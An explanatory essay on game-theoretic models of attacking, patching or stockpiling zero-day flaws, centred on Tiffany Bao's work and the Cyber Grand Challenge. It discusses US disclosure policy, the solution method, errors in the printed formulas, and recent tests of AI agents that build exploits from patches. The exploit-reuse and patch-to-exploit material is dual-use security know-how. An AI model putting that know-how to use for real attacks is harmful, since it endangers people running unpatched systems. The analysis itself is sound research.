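# Tiffany Bao's game-theoretic models of cyber-warfare and the Cyber Grand Challenge

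## The decision to attack, patch or keep a flaw secret

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that neither the software's maker nor the people who run it know about, so no patch for it exists. Whoever finds one can use it to attack somebody, disclose it, or stockpile it. An attack requires an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. Disclosing the flaw lets everyone fix it, including rivals. Stockpiling it means keeping it secret for later use, but a rival may find the same flaw in the meantime or may already have it.

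Tiffany Bao, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, studies how a machine can quickly calculate whether to attack with a flaw, patch it or keep it secret. In her main paper on the subject, *How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues modelled the decision as a game and tested the resulting strategies on data from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines.

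In their model, disclosing a flaw and releasing a patch for it are the same act. They argue that update systems such as Microsoft's make a secret patch unlikely, and that a disclosure usually comes with a patch or a workaround anyway. Attacking and disclosing both reveal information that an opponent can use. In a ricochet attack, a player captures an exploit that an opponent has used and reuses it. In patch-based exploit generation, an attacker works out the flaw from a published patch and builds an exploit for machines that don't have the patch yet. Many machines usually remain unpatched for a while, because patching one computer may take minutes, but an organisation with thousands of them can need days or months.

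This decision now comes up often. According to Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025, as AI systems found flaws faster than companies and governments could fix them. That count excludes stockpiled flaws, which outsiders cannot count.

### How the US government chooses

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the competing interests of the agencies involved), which dates from 2010 and stayed classified until 2014. The journalist Kim Zetter described the steps in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or withhold. The other agencies have five days to say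 how either course would affect their own operations, and if the agencies cannot agree, a review board votes. If the board votes to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. The board reviews withheld flaws every year, or within one business day if it learns that criminals or a foreign state are using them. Some flaws never reach the board, including those that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement.

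The revised charter, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. It is hard for outsiders to tell how closely practice follows this rule, and the best-known figure does not help much. Bao and colleagues cite the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, as disclosing 91% of the zero-days it discovers. The agency's own claim, in NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015), covers only vulnerabilities in products that went through the agency's internal review and that people make or use in the United States. As EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out, this leaves out any flaw that never entered the review. The other 9% were not all kept secret, since they include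 flaws that vendors fixed before the NSA told them.

A bigger problem is that the NSA often attacks with a flaw before disclosing it, according to current and former officials cited in The Japan Times' *NSA says usually discloses software vulnerabilities* (2015). A flaw that the agency had long used in attacks would still count towards the 91%.

More recently, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reported that 39 vulnerabilities were disclosed through the process in fiscal year 2023. It doesn't give the total number reviewed, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate to compare with the older one. The office also doesn't know how many of the 39 were patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The law requires such a count every year, but this seems to be the only one the office has made public.

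Of the 39, 29 were new submissions and ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, which the board had first voted to keep secret before changing its mind. So governments do stockpile flaws and then disclose them, and if the officials are right, they also attack with flaws and then disclose them. A model that allows only one choice per flaw cannot represent these sequences. The process may not last in its current form. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argue that the flood of AI-found vulnerabilities requires changes to it.

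### A game of attacking or disclosing

Game theory studies decisions where the best move depends on what others do. Its usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

*Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010), by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, illustrates both ideas clearly in its "cyber hawk" model. Two states run the same software. State 1 is the first to find a given flaw with probability *p*, and state 2 with probability 1 − *p*. The finder either discloses the flaw, in which case both states score 0 and the game ends, or keeps it secret and prepares an attack. If the finder keeps it secret, the other state may find the flaw too, with a probability that again depends on its skill, and then faces the same choice. If both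 states hold the flaw and intend to attack, state 1 strikes first with probability *q*. The state that strikes first scores +1, and the state that is struck scores −1. A state that finds the flaw never knows whether the other found it first.

If two states are evenly matched, *p* and *q* are both one half. State 2's average score is the negative of state 1's, which is as follows.

| | State 2 attacks | State 2 discloses |
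|---|---|---|
| **State 1 attacks** | 0 | +0.25 |
| **State 1 discloses** | −0.25 | 0 |

If state 1 attacks and state 2 discloses, state 1 gains only when it finds the flaw first and state 2 then fails to find it. Each has a probability of one half, and multiplying them gives one quarter. In every other case, state 2 discloses the flaw and neither state gains.

If both states plan to disclose, either can raise its score from 0 to 0.25 by switching to attack, so mutual disclosure is not an equilibrium. If both plan to attack, a state that switches to disclosure drops from 0 to −0.25, so neither switches. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium here. Moore and colleagues explain why mutual disclosure fails. If a state knows its rival always discloses, the flaw's continued secrecy is evidence that the rival has not found it. The state loses nothing by planning an attack, since at worst the rival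 also finds the flaw and gets it fixed.

When two states are unequal, one may disclose while the other attacks. Suppose they are equally skilled but state 1 is slow to strike, with *q* at 0.2. Against an attacking rival, state 1 averages −0.30 by attacking and −0.25 by disclosing, so it discloses while state 2 still attacks. By the paper's formulas, state 1 switches to disclosing when *q* falls below 0.25. A state more skilled than its rival may also disclose if it is reluctant enough to use what it finds.

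The cyber-hawk result of Moore and colleagues rules out both sides disclosing the flaw. Bao and colleagues describe it correctly in one place, as the claim that at least one player should always attack, and their own model contradicts that claim because they find cases where neither player should attack. Elsewhere in the same paper, they overstate the result as a rule that the first player to discover the flaw should always attack. In Moore and colleagues' model, a player cannot tell whether it is first, and a slow or weak player sometimes does better by disclosing.

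A zero-sum game cannot show a loss to both sides. In the table, mutual attack and mutual disclosure both score 0, as if an unpatched flaw harmed no one but the two rivals. Moore and colleagues include this harm in a second game, about stockpiling without attacking. If only one state holds the flaw, it gets 1 − δ and its rival gets −1 − δ, where δ is the damage that crime and general insecurity do to each country while the flaw stays open. If both stockpile, the advantages cancel and each gets −δ. Equally skilled states both stockpile when δ is at most one third. Above that, one discloses and the other keeps stockpiling. When skills differ, the weaker state is more likely to disclose. Both disclose only in the extreme case where δ equals 1.

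Moore and colleagues give the chance of rediscovery its own parameter, and it strongly affects the results. Both states attack under nearly all conditions when the chance is low. Disclosure becomes more attractive as the chance rises, because a flaw that the rival will probably find anyway is worth less as a secret. The best data they had, on Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004, put the chance of rediscovery before public disclosure at around 8%. They thought it might be close to 1 for the control systems of power grids and refineries, which everyone already knew were insecure.

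Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their models are simple. Attacks always succeed, there are only two states, and neither retaliates. The models depend most on the assumption that a state must use a flaw for either defence or offence, never both. This follows if the vendor fixes the flaw immediately for everyone, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. If patching takes time, a state can disclose a flaw and still attack the machines that remain unpatched.

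### When to strike

The cyber-hawk game also doesn't model when a state should attack. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012), a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, does. According to Bao and colleagues' summary, it finds that waiting lowers a player's chance of winning, so a player who means to attack should do it as soon as possible. But the model assumes that each player knows whether the other has found the flaw, and how long ago. States keep this information secret, and having it would make the decision much easier. Like the cyber-hawk game, this one ends after one action.

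In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) weighed the present stakes against the chance of being able to use the exploit again. That chance depends on the exploit's stealth (how likely the flaw is to stay undiscovered if the attacker uses it) and its persistence (how likely the flaw is to stay undiscovered if the attacker waits).

### Bao and automatic strategy

These models were mostly about states and their generals, whereas Bao studied the same decision for machines. She took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University with David Brumley, whose company built the winning entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The entries were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. By then the technical steps were automated, but people still had to choose among them. "We don't have automatic strategy yet," she told Tkacik (2018), in *Overcoming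 the Human Bottleneck with Autonomy*. People had to decide, for example, whether the system should patch a bug itself or report it to the vendor, and whether a vendor's patch would attract attackers to users who had not installed it. Bao worried that as the number of flaws grew, the people making these decisions would become the bottleneck.

In her dissertation, *Autonomous Computer Security Game*, Bao (2018) studies contests in which every player is an algorithm. In one half she looks for the best strategies and the factors that decide the outcome, and in the other she develops techniques for carrying out the important moves in real systems.

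According to Arizona State University's *Changing the game*, the 2017 paper won the NSA's annual prize for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, from 28 nominations. The paper's opening example is the NSA's own disclosure record. Commenting on the award, Bao said that a security technique has practical merit only so far as it helps to achieve a security goal.

Bao is now an associate professor, according to her Arizona State University staff page, *Tiffany Bao*, and some of her recent work is about finding flaws. A 2025 award from the National Science Foundation pays for five years of work on a tool called SE-bot, according to Arizona State University's *Researcher creates AI-powered tools to outsmart hackers*. SE stands for symbolic execution, a method that replaces a program's inputs with symbols and follows the possible paths through the code to see which ones lead to trouble. Even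 a small program can have thousands of branching points, so experts rely on experience to pick the paths worth following. Bao has collected examples of those choices and is training an AI model on them. One version of SE-bot will react to problems as a human analyst would, and another will try to anticipate them. The 2017 paper is still the place to look for the separate question of what to do with a flaw once SE-bot has found it.

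Bao and colleagues designed the model in that paper to include what they thought earlier models lacked. Players act over many rounds, so they can hold a flaw and attack later, or patch and then attack. Neither player can see whether the other has found the flaw, so each has to guess from network traffic and published patches. Any attack may reveal the flaw to the other side, which can reuse the exploit in a ricochet attack, and any patch may reveal it through patch-based exploit generation. They warn that policy makers who rely on the earlier models, which omit such leaks, can choose the wrong strategy.

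## How the model works and how it is solved

Bao and colleagues' game has two players and a single flaw. The players could be states, companies or hacking programs. The game runs in rounds that can be as short as a minute or as long as a day. In each round a player either knows the flaw or doesn't, and a player who knows it also has a working exploit. Bao and colleagues accept that finding and exploiting a flaw are different skills, but they merge the two because states often buy flaws as finished exploits. They treat multiple flaws as separate games.

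A player who knows about the flaw can attack, patch or stockpile, while a player who doesn't can only do nothing. Once either player releases a patch, the flaw is public and the game enters a second phase, in which a player with an exploit can only attack or hold back.

Five quantities describe each player's skills and what it stands to gain.

| Symbol | Meaning for player *i* |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of finding the flaw independently in a given round |
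| *q* | Chance of capturing an exploit that the rival has just used, which makes a ricochet attack possible |
| *h* | Progress of patching, counted in rounds since disclosure |
| δ | Number of rounds needed to build an exploit from a published patch |
| *u* | Gain from attacking in a given round |

All except δ can change from round to round. Together they determine how knowledge of the flaw spreads. If player 1 attacks a rival who doesn't know the flaw, the rival stays ignorant only if it neither finds the flaw nor captures the exploit, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). With *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.9, that probability is 0.05, so the rival has a 95% chance of learning the flaw in a single round of attacking.

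Before disclosure, a player who attacks gains *u* and the rival loses the same amount. If both attack, player 1 scores *u*₁ − *u*₂. Stockpiling scores nothing. If either player releases a patch, both score 0 for that round, even if the other attacked.

After disclosure, an attack earns *u* multiplied by the share of the rival's machines that still lack the patch. If *u* is 20 and the rival has patched 30% of its machines, the attack earns 14. Both players know these rules, but they don't always know their own scores, because a player can fail to notice an attack.

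### Turning beliefs into part of the game

This is a partially observable stochastic game, meaning it has rounds and chance events, and the players don't see the whole state. Such games are very hard to solve. Player 1's best move depends on whether it thinks player 2 has the flaw, what player 2 thinks about player 1, what player 2 thinks player 1 thinks, and so on without end. A player who stops after a few levels can lose to a rival who reasons one level further.

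The game is still hard to solve when it is zero-sum. In chess, the position after each move is a smaller game that both players can see, so a program can solve it separately. Players with different private information have no such shared position. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) gives this as the reason these games are hard to break into subgames and solve one after another.

Bao and colleagues avoid the regress by making all five quantities public. Player 1 knows how skilled player 2 is, perhaps from earlier encounters, so it can calculate the probability that player 2 has found the flaw. Player 2 can do the same for player 1, and each can reproduce the other's calculation. The researchers then add both probabilities to the state of the game, which now consists of the round number, the round in which a patch came out (if one did), and the beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂. Player 2 assigns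 probability *b*₁ to player 1 knowing the flaw, and player 1 assigns probability *b*₂ to player 2 knowing it. A move in the new game is a conditional plan, for example to attack if the player knows the flaw and otherwise to do nothing.

Suppose *b*₂ is 0.5 and player 2 has a 0.5 chance of finding the flaw in each round. After a round without attacks, player 2 is still ignorant only if it didn't know the flaw before and didn't find it this time. The new belief is

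*b*₂ = 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

If player 1 attacked during the round, player 2 must also have failed to capture the exploit. With *q*₂ at 0.9, the new belief is

*b*₂ = 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.9) = 0.975.

So player 1's attack makes it almost certain that player 2 can exploit the flaw too. If player 2 notices the attack, *b*₁ rises to 1, because only a player who knows of the flaw could have launched it. Releasing a patch also raises the rival's belief to 1.

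### The calculation

To solve the converted game, Bao and colleagues adapted the method that Shapley set out in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Let *V*(*s*) be the total that player 1 will score from state *s* onwards if both players choose well. Then

*V*(*s*) = max over *a*₁ of min over *a*₂ of [ *R*(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) *V*(*s*′) ].

*R* is player 1's expected score in the current round when the players choose the plans *a*₁ and *a*₂. *P* is the probability that the game then moves to state *s*′, and the sum covers every possible next state. Player 1 assumes that player 2 will answer each plan with the one that is worst for player 1, and picks the plan with the best worst case.

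If neither player ever discloses the flaw, the game can go on forever and the total can be infinite. The researchers therefore choose a last round and set *V* to 0 from there on, so the program has a known value to calculate back from. The cut-off has to be late enough not to distort the recommended strategies. In the one case they tested, the players' strategies stopped changing once the cut-off reached three rounds.

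The second phase, after one player discloses the flaw, is much simpler. A theorem shows that the other player should attack as soon as it has an exploit and keep attacking until the discloser has finished patching. Before disclosure, a player might hold back because an attack could give its rival the exploit. The discloser already has it, so that risk is gone. Attacking adds to the score as long as unpatched machines remain, while waiting adds nothing, and the next state of the game is the same either way. The theorem assumes that attacking has no other downside. A country that feared retaliation, or didn't want to reveal how it breaks into networks, might still hold back.

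That leaves only the discloser with a decision. If its rival already has an exploit, it should attack too. If the rival is still working on one, an attack earns points now but may let the rival capture an exploit before the δ rounds end. Deciding whether to attack is therefore a Markov decision process, a problem in which one decision-maker faces chance but no opponent. This is far easier to solve than a game.

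The program, written in Python, solved games of up to 50 rounds within seconds. A 50-round game took ten seconds, according to the researchers' poster. That is fast enough for a contest between machines if each round lasts longer than the calculation.

Bao and colleagues also claim that the running time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds. This is plausible if *p* and *q* stay constant, as they do in the paper's worked cases. A belief then depends only on how many rounds have passed, how many of them included an attack and whether anyone noticed. If *q* changes from round to round, the belief also depends on which rounds included the attacks, and the number of possible beliefs can double with every round. The model allows *q* to change, but the timing test used one fixed set of parameters.

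### Does the method find an equilibrium?

The max-min equation lets each player choose only a definite plan, called a pure strategy, but some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose player 1 can attack one of two servers and player 2 can guard one of them. Player 1 scores +1 if it hits the unguarded server and −1 otherwise. If player 1 has to choose first, player 2 can guard the same server, so the best score player 1 can guarantee is −1. If player 2 has to choose first, player 1 can attack the other server and score +1. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player can always do better by switching. The solution is for both players to choose by tossing a coin, which gives each an average score of 0.

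A max-min calculation over pure strategies finds an equilibrium only where the game has a saddle point, meaning that the answer is the same whichever player commits first. Shapley avoided this problem by letting players randomise. His paper contains the first proof that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have an equilibrium, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Bao and colleagues look for pure equilibria but don't prove that their game always has one. They point out that all equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same scores, so if the game has pure equilibria, it doesn't matter which one the program finds.

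Zero-sum games often have no pure equilibrium. According to *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, the mathematician Goldman showed that when payoffs are random, the chance of a pure equilibrium falls towards zero as the number of strategies grows. The chance is 30% when each player has three strategies, as Bao's players do before disclosure.

Bao's payoffs aren't random, though, and a saddle point certainly exists in one situation. If both players have found the flaw and both know this, then once one of them patches, the other's move in that round changes neither the scores nor what follows. Neither player gains by departing from mutual patching, so it is a saddle point. This argument fails when a player is unsure whether its rival has found the flaw, because patching may then reveal it to the rival.

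When a game has no saddle point, the program still returns a plan for player 1, but only a cautious one, calculated as if player 2 could see each move before replying. Swapping the players' labels could change the recommendation. Users could detect this by also running the calculation with player 2 committing first and comparing the results. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can fix this by finding the best random mix of plans, which is almost instant when each side has three plans.

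### What the beliefs leave out

The conversion itself has a more serious problem. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a standard way of turning a game with hidden information into one about beliefs. The shared state is a probability distribution over everything hidden, given only what every player has seen. Each move is a rule that tells a player what to do for each thing it might privately know, and Bao's conditional plans are such rules. To get a workable shared state, Sang and Maheshwari have to assume that these probabilities don't depend on the players' strategies.

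In Bao's game, a player's actions can reveal whether it has the flaw. Suppose player 2 always attacks once it has the flaw and player 1 always notices attacks. A round without an attack then proves that player 2 didn't have the flaw when the round began. In the worked example, *b*₂, the probability that player 2 has the flaw, should be 0.5 after such a round, because that is the chance that player 2 found the flaw during it. The updating formula gives 0.75. The same reasoning applies to a rival that always patches what it finds, as in Moore and colleagues' argument against mutual disclosure. Bao and colleagues concede that their players don't reason this way and suggest solving the game separately under different conditions on the parameters.

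The converted game also gives players information they shouldn't have. When player 2 notices an attack, *b*₁ jumps to 1, and *b*₁ is part of a state that both players can supposedly see. Player 1 would therefore know that player 2 had caught the attack and held the exploit. In the original game, player 1 can't know this, and that uncertainty is a large part of what makes attacking risky.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, distinguishes exact reductions from structural analogies. In an exact reduction, a theorem guarantees that the solutions carry over from one model to the other, while in a structural analogy the models look alike but the solutions may differ. Bao's conversion is a structural analogy, so an equilibrium of the converted game may not be an equilibrium of the original, though the strategies it produces may still be good.

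Because its parameters are public, the model also rules out bluffing. In practice, a player could make its rivals underestimate its skill at building exploits by never attacking. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave deception for future work. This is a big omission for a model of states, which work hard to hide their capabilities. It matters less for contests in which players can estimate one another's skills from published scores, although a clever program could try to manipulate those scores too.

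### Errors in the printed formulas

Anyone programming the model from the paper has to correct several formulas first. Bao and colleagues define *h* as the share of vulnerable machines that a player has patched, and their poster repeats the definition. But the reward formula multiplies the value of an attack by *h*, so an attack would earn nothing against a completely unpatched rival and the most against a fully patched one. The formula makes sense only if *h* is the unpatched share. The curves in the paper's worked cases start at 1 and fall, as an unpatched share would, but then jump back to 1 instead of reaching 0 when patching should be complete.

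The paper also reverses the belief weights when it averages the rewards. It gives weight *b* to the case in which a player doesn't know the flaw and 1 − *b* to the case in which it does, so a belief of 0.975 would count as only a 2.5% chance that the rival holds the flaw. A later formula, for the game after disclosure, has the weights in the right order.

That later formula has a different fault. It averages the score from the discloser's best move against an armed rival with the score from its best move against an unarmed one. These may be different moves, and the discloser has to pick one without knowing which rival it faces, so the formula can overstate its score.

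The printed rules for moving between states also contain an error. If player 1 plans to patch whenever it knows the flaw, the rules send the game into the second phase with certainty, even if *b*₁ is 0.1 and player 1 most likely has nothing to patch.

It is hard to tell how many of these errors reached the program, because the paper's pseudo-code calls the reward function without defining it. Some evidence suggests that the patching curve, at least, was only misprinted. When Bao and colleagues lengthened one of their test games to 15 rounds, the total scores levelled off. If attacks had regained their full value after patching ended, the totals would have kept changing.

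### Solving a similar game by simulation

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) took a different approach to a game of the same mathematical type in *CyGym*. Their simulator contains a network of computers, an attacker who probes and exploits them, and a defender who can scan, clean, update or disconnect them. The game isn't zero-sum, because the defender also earns points for the ordinary work its machines complete, and defending them interrupts that work.

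CyGym models a zero-day vulnerability as private information. Both players know how likely the attacker is to hold each possible exploit, but only the attacker knows which one it holds. The defender learns the exploit as soon as the attacker uses it, whereas in Bao's model the victim captures an exploit only with probability *q*.

Lanier and Vorobeychik judged exact belief updates intractable, so their players act on a limited history of their observations. The program starts with a few simple strategies for each side and finds an equilibrium in which each player can choose randomly among them. It then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to train a strategy for each player that does better against the other's current mixture. It adds these strategies to the collection and repeats. This avoids the saddle-point problem, but the result is only approximate.

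They tested the method on a simulation of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against US critical infrastructure. In the version with one zero-day exploit, the trained attacker averaged 612 points against the trained defender, while an attacker that moved at random averaged 468. Against the trained attacker, the trained defender averaged −32, compared with −108 for no defence and about −1,500 for a fixed schedule of scans and resets.

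Lanier and Vorobeychik take such comparisons as confirmation that they found an approximate equilibrium. The evidence is weaker because they compared their strategies with only a few simple ones, whereas an approximate equilibrium requires that no strategy does appreciably better. The experiments also used a network of just ten devices.

CyGym can't replace Bao's model for deciding whether to attack, patch or stockpile. Its attacker has no machines to protect and its defender can't reuse a captured exploit against the attacker, so neither player has to choose between using a flaw and fixing it.

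## What the model recommends, and how it depends on speed

Bao and colleagues use two examples, Case I and Case II, to show that the best strategy isn't always to attack or always to disclose.

### Case I: disclose, patch, then attack

In Case I, each player has a 50% chance of finding the flaw in any round. Player 1 earns 1 point for each round it attacks, while player 2 earns 20, because player 1 has far more vulnerable machines. Player 2 captures 90% of the exploits used against it, and player 1 captures 20%. Player 1 patches 90% of its machines in one round, while player 2 patches 10% per round. Both need 20 rounds to build an exploit from a patch.

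According to the program, player 1 should disclose the flaw, hold back while it patches, and attack two rounds after disclosure.

Attacking before disclosure would be a mistake for player 1, because player 2 would probably capture the exploit. Once both players attack, player 1 loses a net 19 points every round for as long as the flaw stays secret. After disclosure, player 2 can take at most 22 points, even if it already has an exploit: 20 while none of player 1's machines have the patch, and 2 more when a tenth of them still lack it.

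The model recommends waiting after disclosure because an immediate attack risks a ricochet. Suppose player 2 has no exploit yet. If player 1 attacks immediately, it gains 1 point, but player 2 has a 90% chance of capturing the exploit. In the next round, player 2 could use it on the tenth of player 1's machines that is still unpatched, and player 1 would lose 2 points. The expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, which is more than the gain. If player 1 waits one round, it finishes patching before player 2 can reply. It can then attack without risk until player 2 has finished patching too.

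This explains why player 1 waits, but we can't re-derive the exact delay from the paper because the printed table leaves player 1's patching curve undefined for rounds 2 to 9. The calculation above assumes that patching ends in round 2 and that the count starts in the round after disclosure. If the count starts in the round of disclosure, as the paper's formulas imply, player 1 could attack one round sooner.

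The delay also depends on how likely player 1 thinks it is that player 2 already has an exploit, since waiting is pointless if player 2 has one. If that probability is *b*₂, the expected loss from attacking immediately is 1.8 × (1 − *b*₂), which is smaller than the 1-point gain once *b*₂ exceeds about 0.44. With a 50% chance of discovery per round, *b*₂ passes that level after one round even if it starts at zero. The published parameters don't include a starting belief.

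Bao and colleagues also varied the length of this game. In a one-round game, player 1 patches and player 2 attacks. In a two-round game, player 1 discloses first and attacks in the second round, and in longer games it waits until the third round to attack. They conclude that players are more aggressive in shorter games, and that this explains why the one-shot cyber-hawk model gives poor advice. The evidence for this is thin, because although player 1 attacks a round earlier in the two-round game, which ends before player 2 can reply, it doesn't attack at all in the one-round game.

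### Case II: neither player attacks

In Case II, player 1 has an 80% chance of finding a flaw each round, compared with 1% for player 2. Player 1 also earns 2 points per attack instead of 1. Bao and colleagues report that both players should disclose the flaw when they find it and neither should attack.

Their explanation covers only player 1. If it attacks, it risks a damaging ricochet. If it stockpiles the flaw, player 2 may find it too and attack. Disclosure is safe because player 2 needs 20 rounds to build an exploit from the patch, and player 1 will have finished patching by then.

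They then changed one ability at a time. When neither player can capture exploits, both attack until the end of the game. When player 2 takes 20 rounds to patch instead of ten, player 1 attacks the machines player 2 hasn't patched yet. They conclude that to deter attacks, a player needs to be good at both capturing exploits and patching.

The printed numbers don't support this conclusion, though it is plausible. Player 1 patches as fast in Case II as in Case I, and an attack right after disclosure gains 2 points and risks 1.8, so player 1 should attack even sooner than in Case I. The result makes more sense if the table contains a misprint and both players patch 10% of their machines per round. Both would then finish patching at the same time, and an early attack would expose player 1 to heavy losses. Even so, player 1 could gain 0.2 points by attacking in the last round of patching, when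 player 2 has no time to reply.

Player 2 seems to have no reason for its decision to disclose. If player 1 has already found the flaw, it will patch anyway, and player 2's move makes no difference. If player 1 hasn't found it, player 2 earns 20 points by attacking and nothing that round by disclosing. Case II is therefore weak evidence against Moore and colleagues' claim that at least one player should attack.

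The analysis of the variation without ricochets is also incomplete, because Bao and colleagues argue that attacking beats stockpiling but don't compare attacking with patching. After 11 rounds, the chance that player 2 has found the flaw passes 10%. Player 1 then loses more than 2 points per round on average while gaining only 2, so in a long game player 1 should eventually patch.

Benkő and Biczók (2024), in *The Cyber Alliance Game*, complain that Bao's paper offers no high-level insights into cyber-warfare. That is a little harsh, but the paper's two hand-picked examples can't show where the best move changes. A player needs realistic parameter values to apply the model.

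### How often captured exploits can be reused

The 90% capture rate in both cases has some experimental support. In *Your Exploit is Mine* (2017), Bao, Wang and colleagues presented ShellSwap, a program that replaces the attacker's payload in a captured exploit with a new one. They tried five payloads on each of 20 exploits for Cyber Grand Challenge programs. ShellSwap produced a working exploit in 88 of the 100 cases, compared with 31 for an earlier method.

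This success rate applies only after a player has captured an exploit, but *q* also includes the chance of noticing the attack. A player that notices half of all attacks and converts 88% of those exploits has a *q* of 0.44. Conversion also has to be quick. ShellSwap took about 20 seconds on average for 57 of its successes, but more than two and a half hours for the other 31. If rounds last a minute, those 31 would come too late for the next round. ShellSwap also needs exploits that work when replayed, so encryption or a one-time code can stop it from working.

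### How fast attackers can exploit a patch

In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* that a program could generate exploits from patches. They did this for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and in the fastest case in under 30 seconds. But they counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. A 2008 post on the Errata Security blog, *Automatic patch-based exploit generation*, objected that these weren't working exploits and that the method automated only one of many steps.

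AI systems can now automate the other steps for some flaws. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's model Claude Mythos Preview recent patches for Firefox and Windows. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on compiled programs without their source code. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could trigger flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but not whether it could fully exploit them. The table shows the best system's results in each test.

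| Test | Patches | Flaws triggered | Working exploits | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Xiao and colleagues | 18 | 14 | 8 | First exploit in just under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Windows, Xiao and colleagues | 21 | 18 | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Compiled programs, Wijayadi and colleagues | 100 | 88 | 20 | 2.1 hours and $28 per task on average |
| Linux kernel, Pu and colleagues | 100 | 56 | Not tested | 12 minutes and $2.50 per success on average |

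For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

The tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. The Firefox test used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, and the Windows test started from an ordinary user account on the target machine. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned on standard protections for the 20 programs their best agent had exploited, the agent succeeded on only two.

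These results don't fit the model's assumption that every player succeeds in building an exploit from a patch after a fixed number of rounds, δ. For some flaws, the time needed has fallen from weeks to hours, while for others the systems found no exploit within their budgets.

The patch itself helps the agent. Wijayadi and colleagues ran the best agent on 20 of the compiled programs, and it exploited five when it had the patched version and two when it didn't.

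### How fast defenders patch, and how often rivals find the same flaw

Patching is still much slower. Xiao and colleagues report that Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Fixes for the Firefox flaws were visible in the public source code for a median of 19 days before users could install them. Linux fixes often take dozens of days to reach versions such as Ubuntu and Android, and sometimes more than half a year, according to Pu and colleagues.

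Case I assumes that player 1 can patch in two rounds while its rival needs 20 to build an exploit. The model also assumes that patching starts as soon as the flaw is public. But with Firefox and Linux, attackers can study a fix while almost every user still lacks it.

The chance of independent rediscovery is harder to measure, because rivals hide what they have found. Wijayadi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their best agent found the target flaw in 11 of 20 programs without the patch or any description of the flaw. The flaws came from collections built on automated testing, so they may be easier to find than those states stockpile. Still, a 55% success rate with one attempt per program suggests that Moore and colleagues' estimate of 8% is out of date.

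### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Bao's model treats finding a flaw and building an exploit as one step, but AI may be improving at them at different rates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure exploiting flaws. It was less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding them.

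The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had already scanned.

In the model, *p* is the chance that a player finds the flaw in a given round and can exploit it. If a player has a 10% chance of finding a flaw and can exploit 20% of what it finds, *p* is 2%. If it learns to exploit 40%, *p* doubles to 4%, even though the player is no better at finding flaws. The model also leaves out players that have found a flaw but can't exploit it. Such a player can't attack, so it should patch unless it expects to build an exploit later.

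When players are better at exploiting flaws, keeping a flaw secret is riskier, because a rival that already knows about it is more likely to be able to use it. This gives a player with more to lose, like player 1 in Case I, a stronger reason to disclose, while a player with less to lose has a stronger reason to attack before its rival patches.

But it also makes disclosure riskier. Suppose player 2 in Case I could build an exploit from the patch in one round instead of 20. Player 2 would then have an exploit while a tenth of player 1's machines were still unpatched, whether or not player 1 had attacked. Waiting would no longer protect player 1, so player 1 should attack right after disclosing.

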